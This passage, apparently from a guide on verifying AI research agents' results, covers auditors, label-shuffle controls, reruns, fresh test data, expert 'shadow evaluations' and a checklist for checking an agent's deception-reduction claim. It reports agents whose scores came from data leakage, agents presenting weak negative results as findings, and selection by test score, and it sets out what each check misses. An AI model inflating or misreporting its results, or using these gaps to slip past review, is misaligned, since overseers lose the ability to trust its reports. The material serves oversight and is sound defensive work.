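Reading the same work repeatedly finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. On general-purpose code, Dong's auditor caught 10.7% of defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings. Over those eight readings, it also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. The defective programs had already passed a set of visible tests, so they were harder to catch than typical bugs.

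Ordinary software is more reliable for narrow questions. Dong tested a program that checks whether each number in a report matches the file it supposedly came from. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually after working out the right answer from the code, although two of its flags rested on mistaken calculations. In another test, on tables of data, the auditor missed all 20 with a shuffled prediction target and all 20 with duplicated rows. Errors that involve many rows call for a program that computes over the data.

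A model can also judge an experiment's design before anyone looks at the results. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Tampered ML* because automated alignment research depends on it. They rewrote experiments from published papers as proposals, then made a second version of each with one added flaw, such as data leakage or circular evaluation. A model succeeded on a pair only if it picked the sounder version in both orders, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The best models succeeded on about 78% of 1,858 pairs. The researchers had removed the easiest pairs, so this probably understates how well models do on ordinary flaws. In one error that is worrying for leakage audits, a model preferred a design that leaked information because the proposal openly disclosed the leak.

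### Retraining on shuffled labels

As a control, a reviewer who can rerun the experiment can shuffle the training labels at random, train again and score the new model as before. Shuffling removes the real connection between inputs and labels, so the score should fall to chance. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to reusing published AI models, gives the expected AUC as about 0.5 and treats a much higher score as a possible sign of leakage or of an error in the evaluation.

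*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested a classifier of brain recordings by shuffling the labels. The classifier's AUC was 0.793 with the real labels and averaged 0.502 over 100 shuffles. No shuffle reached 0.793, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.0099. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), classifiers that read a language model's internal activity were 69% to 91% accurate on a three-way task. With shuffled labels they averaged 33%, which is chance. Both results passed the control, so they don't show how often it catches a leak.

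How the reviewer shuffles the labels determines what the control can catch. Suppose the hospital has split its notes one by one, so the same patients are in the training and test sets. If the reviewer shuffles only the training labels, a model that recognizes a patient will recall the wrong diagnosis, so its score will fall to chance and the leak will go unnoticed. The reviewer should instead shuffle diagnoses between patients before the split, giving all of one patient's notes the same random diagnosis. A model can still score well by recognizing patients, which exposes the leak.

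Shuffling can also expose selection by test score if the reviewer repeats the whole search. With random yes-or-no diagnoses, no model can have a true accuracy above 50%, so a winning score of about 56%, as in the coin-flip example, comes from the search alone. This version takes a lot of compute because it repeats all the training.

In weak-to-strong research, the reviewer could shuffle the weak teacher's labels and rerun the method. The mathematics method that chose the most common answer would have kept its high score, which would have shown that it learned nothing from the teacher. A pretrained language model may beat chance before any training on the teacher's labels, so its score with shuffled labels should be no better than its score before that training.

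The control can't detect an input that reveals the answer, such as the drug data in the hypertension study, because shuffling breaks that link along with every legitimate one. The reviewer has to check whether each input would be available when the model makes its prediction. *LeakBench* (2026) automates such checks for clinical models. On one of its tasks, leakage accounted for the entire apparent lead of two agents, which scored about 0.45 on AUPRC, a measure of how well a model finds rare cases, while sound agents scored between 0.25 and 0.33.

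### Ceilings, reruns and new data

Comparing a score with a known ceiling takes almost no effort, but it misses replacement data that produce ordinary scores, as in the symbol task.

Rerunning the final code with its original random seed tests whether the code produces the reported number. When Dong did this with 74 faulty reports, the check caught all but four. In those four, the right answer was so close to zero that its difference from the reported number fell within the comparison's tolerance. The check would not catch a leak in the code, because the rerun would reproduce it.

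Rerunning an experiment with new seeds tests whether the original run was lucky. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 seeds will then score about 1.9 points above the typical result on average. The average of five new seeds has a standard error of only 0.45 points, so it should usually reveal most of that luck. The reviewer has to choose the seeds and their number in advance and report the average, because picking the best rerun would again select for luck. New seeds can't correct for luck in the test items, because every rerun uses the same ones. Ding and colleagues found that outsiders often can't repeat even the original run.

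A newly collected dataset can reveal that a model was fitted to the old test items, whether through contamination or repeated selection. DiscoveryAgent had trained 190 configurations of models that identify nearby galaxies, over 16 rounds. Queen and colleagues ran a similar check by retraining two of the best on a separately built sample and comparing them with other methods. The better one had an AUC of 0.971, against 0.951 for an earlier classifier made by astronomers. The ranking stayed the same when they removed test galaxies that had also been in the development data.

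This is good evidence that the model's lead was not an accident of the original data. It doesn't show how inflated the original scores were, because Queen and colleagues also changed the definition of a nearby galaxy. The new sample came from the same surveys, so any quirks of those surveys would affect both samples. The weak-to-strong study had a similar limitation, because its agents' shortcuts kept working on new mathematics problems.

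The new dataset must also be large enough for the claim. Suppose two models are each right about 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Measuring the difference between them to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 2 \times 0.21 \times (1-0.5)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

new items. A few hundred would be enough to expose a gain of 10 points that was entirely spurious, but not a gain of 2.

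New items don't help if a related model labels them, so people should regrade a random sample, as with any LLM judge. Ebadian and colleagues did this for their automatically built test, using reviewers with graduate training. The results implied that 86% of all the pairs in the test were valid, so some of the best models' apparent mistakes may be faults in the test.

### Shadow evaluations

All of these controls assume that the score answers the research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a check for research that has no score, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

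Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data in tables have changed since a model's training. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access.

The authors rejected both of the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had handled the engineering almost entirely alone, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The failures were in scientific judgment. The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, abandoned the ideas too early, and presented the weak negative results as findings. A reviewer also criticized the personas paper for using "a weak and potentially circular measure".

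Both papers could have passed a check that traced every number to its source. The agent's own AI reviewer noticed many of the same problems as the human experts and never recommended acceptance, but it was milder than they were and usually returned a "weak reject". Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its reviews too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

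Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected the study's design or interpretation. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The results therefore don't seem specific to one model, though stronger models have since appeared.

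Hiding which papers are by AI would make the reviews fairer, though a reviewer might recognize the style. *Into the Unknown* (2026) does part of this by giving scientists three AI-written follow-ups to their papers, in random order and without naming the models. It uses their comments to test an automatic grader. On average, the grader's criteria covered 89% of the scientists' criticisms of a paper's scientific quality and impact. This means the grader looks for those problems, which is easier than judging how serious they are.

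### Choosing the checks

The table matches each way of losing independence with a check. Only some of these checks have a measured detection rate.

| Mechanism | Check | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | Search the training files, then test on new questions | Rewording, and questions the base model has memorized | PostTrainBench's judge flagged 23 cases, with no known error rate |
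| Answers found online during the test | Block the pages and rerun | Pages nobody has identified | Anthropic's rerun lowered a score from 86.81% to 86.57% |
| The same person or item in training and test | Compare identifiers, or shuffle labels by person | One person under two identifiers | Correcting the split lowered the score in Meiklejohn's project |
| Inputs that give the answer away | Check when each input becomes available | Wrong or missing dates | *LeakBench*: 0.45 with leakage, 0.25 to 0.33 without |
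| Invented or misreported numbers | Trace numbers to files and rerun the code | Leaks that the code reproduces | Dong: tracing caught 49 of 49 inconsistent reports and 0 of 25 consistent ones, and rerunning missed 4 of 74 |
| A test written by the model being scored | Use tests from several other sources | Mistakes that all the sources share | Pooling questions from seven models reduced average self-bias to 0.005 |
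| Labels or a judge related to the model | Have people regrade a random sample | Mistakes that people share | Correction with held-out data cut one judge's bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points |
| Selection by test score | Audit the logs, then score once on new data | Unlogged runs, or gains too small for the new test | Luo and colleagues: the audit caught 67% of cases, with 27% false alarms |
| A lucky seed | Average several new seeds | Luck in the test items | Follows from the arithmetic, with no measured detection rate |
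| An experiment that doesn't answer the question | Ask an expert on that question | The expert's own preferences | Kirgis and colleagues: experts rejected both papers |

Suppose an agent reports that its training method makes a model less deceptive. A reviewer could run the following checks on the result, starting with the one that takes the least work. If a check fails, the reviewer should stop there, because the result has to change and running the later checks on it would be wasted work.

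1. Run a program that traces every reported number to a file, compares the score with any known ceiling, and searches for test items in the training data. This takes minutes if the pipeline kept good records.
2. Trace the test labels and the judge to the models that produced them. If any are related to the trained model, treat the score as provisional until people have regraded a sample.
3. Have a model from another company audit the code and logs. People should read everything it flags and a random sample of what it clears.
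4. Rerun the final code with its original seed, then with five new seeds chosen in advance. Training took about 30 minutes in the ten-failures project, so the new seeds would add only a few hours of computing.
5. Train again with the labels shuffled. If the method has no labels, train on a similar amount of unrelated text to see whether any extra training would have produced the gain.
6. Have people rate a random sample of conversations without knowing which model produced them. At three minutes each, 400 conversations from the trained model and 400 from the untrained one would take 40 hours.
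7. Score the final model once on a new test of deception that the agent has never optimized for. Include harmless requests, so that a model can't do well just by refusing more often.
8. Ask a researcher who has worked on deception whether the experiments support the claim. Doing this last saves the expert's time for results that have survived the other checks, although an early look at the plan could prevent a badly designed project from reaching this stage.
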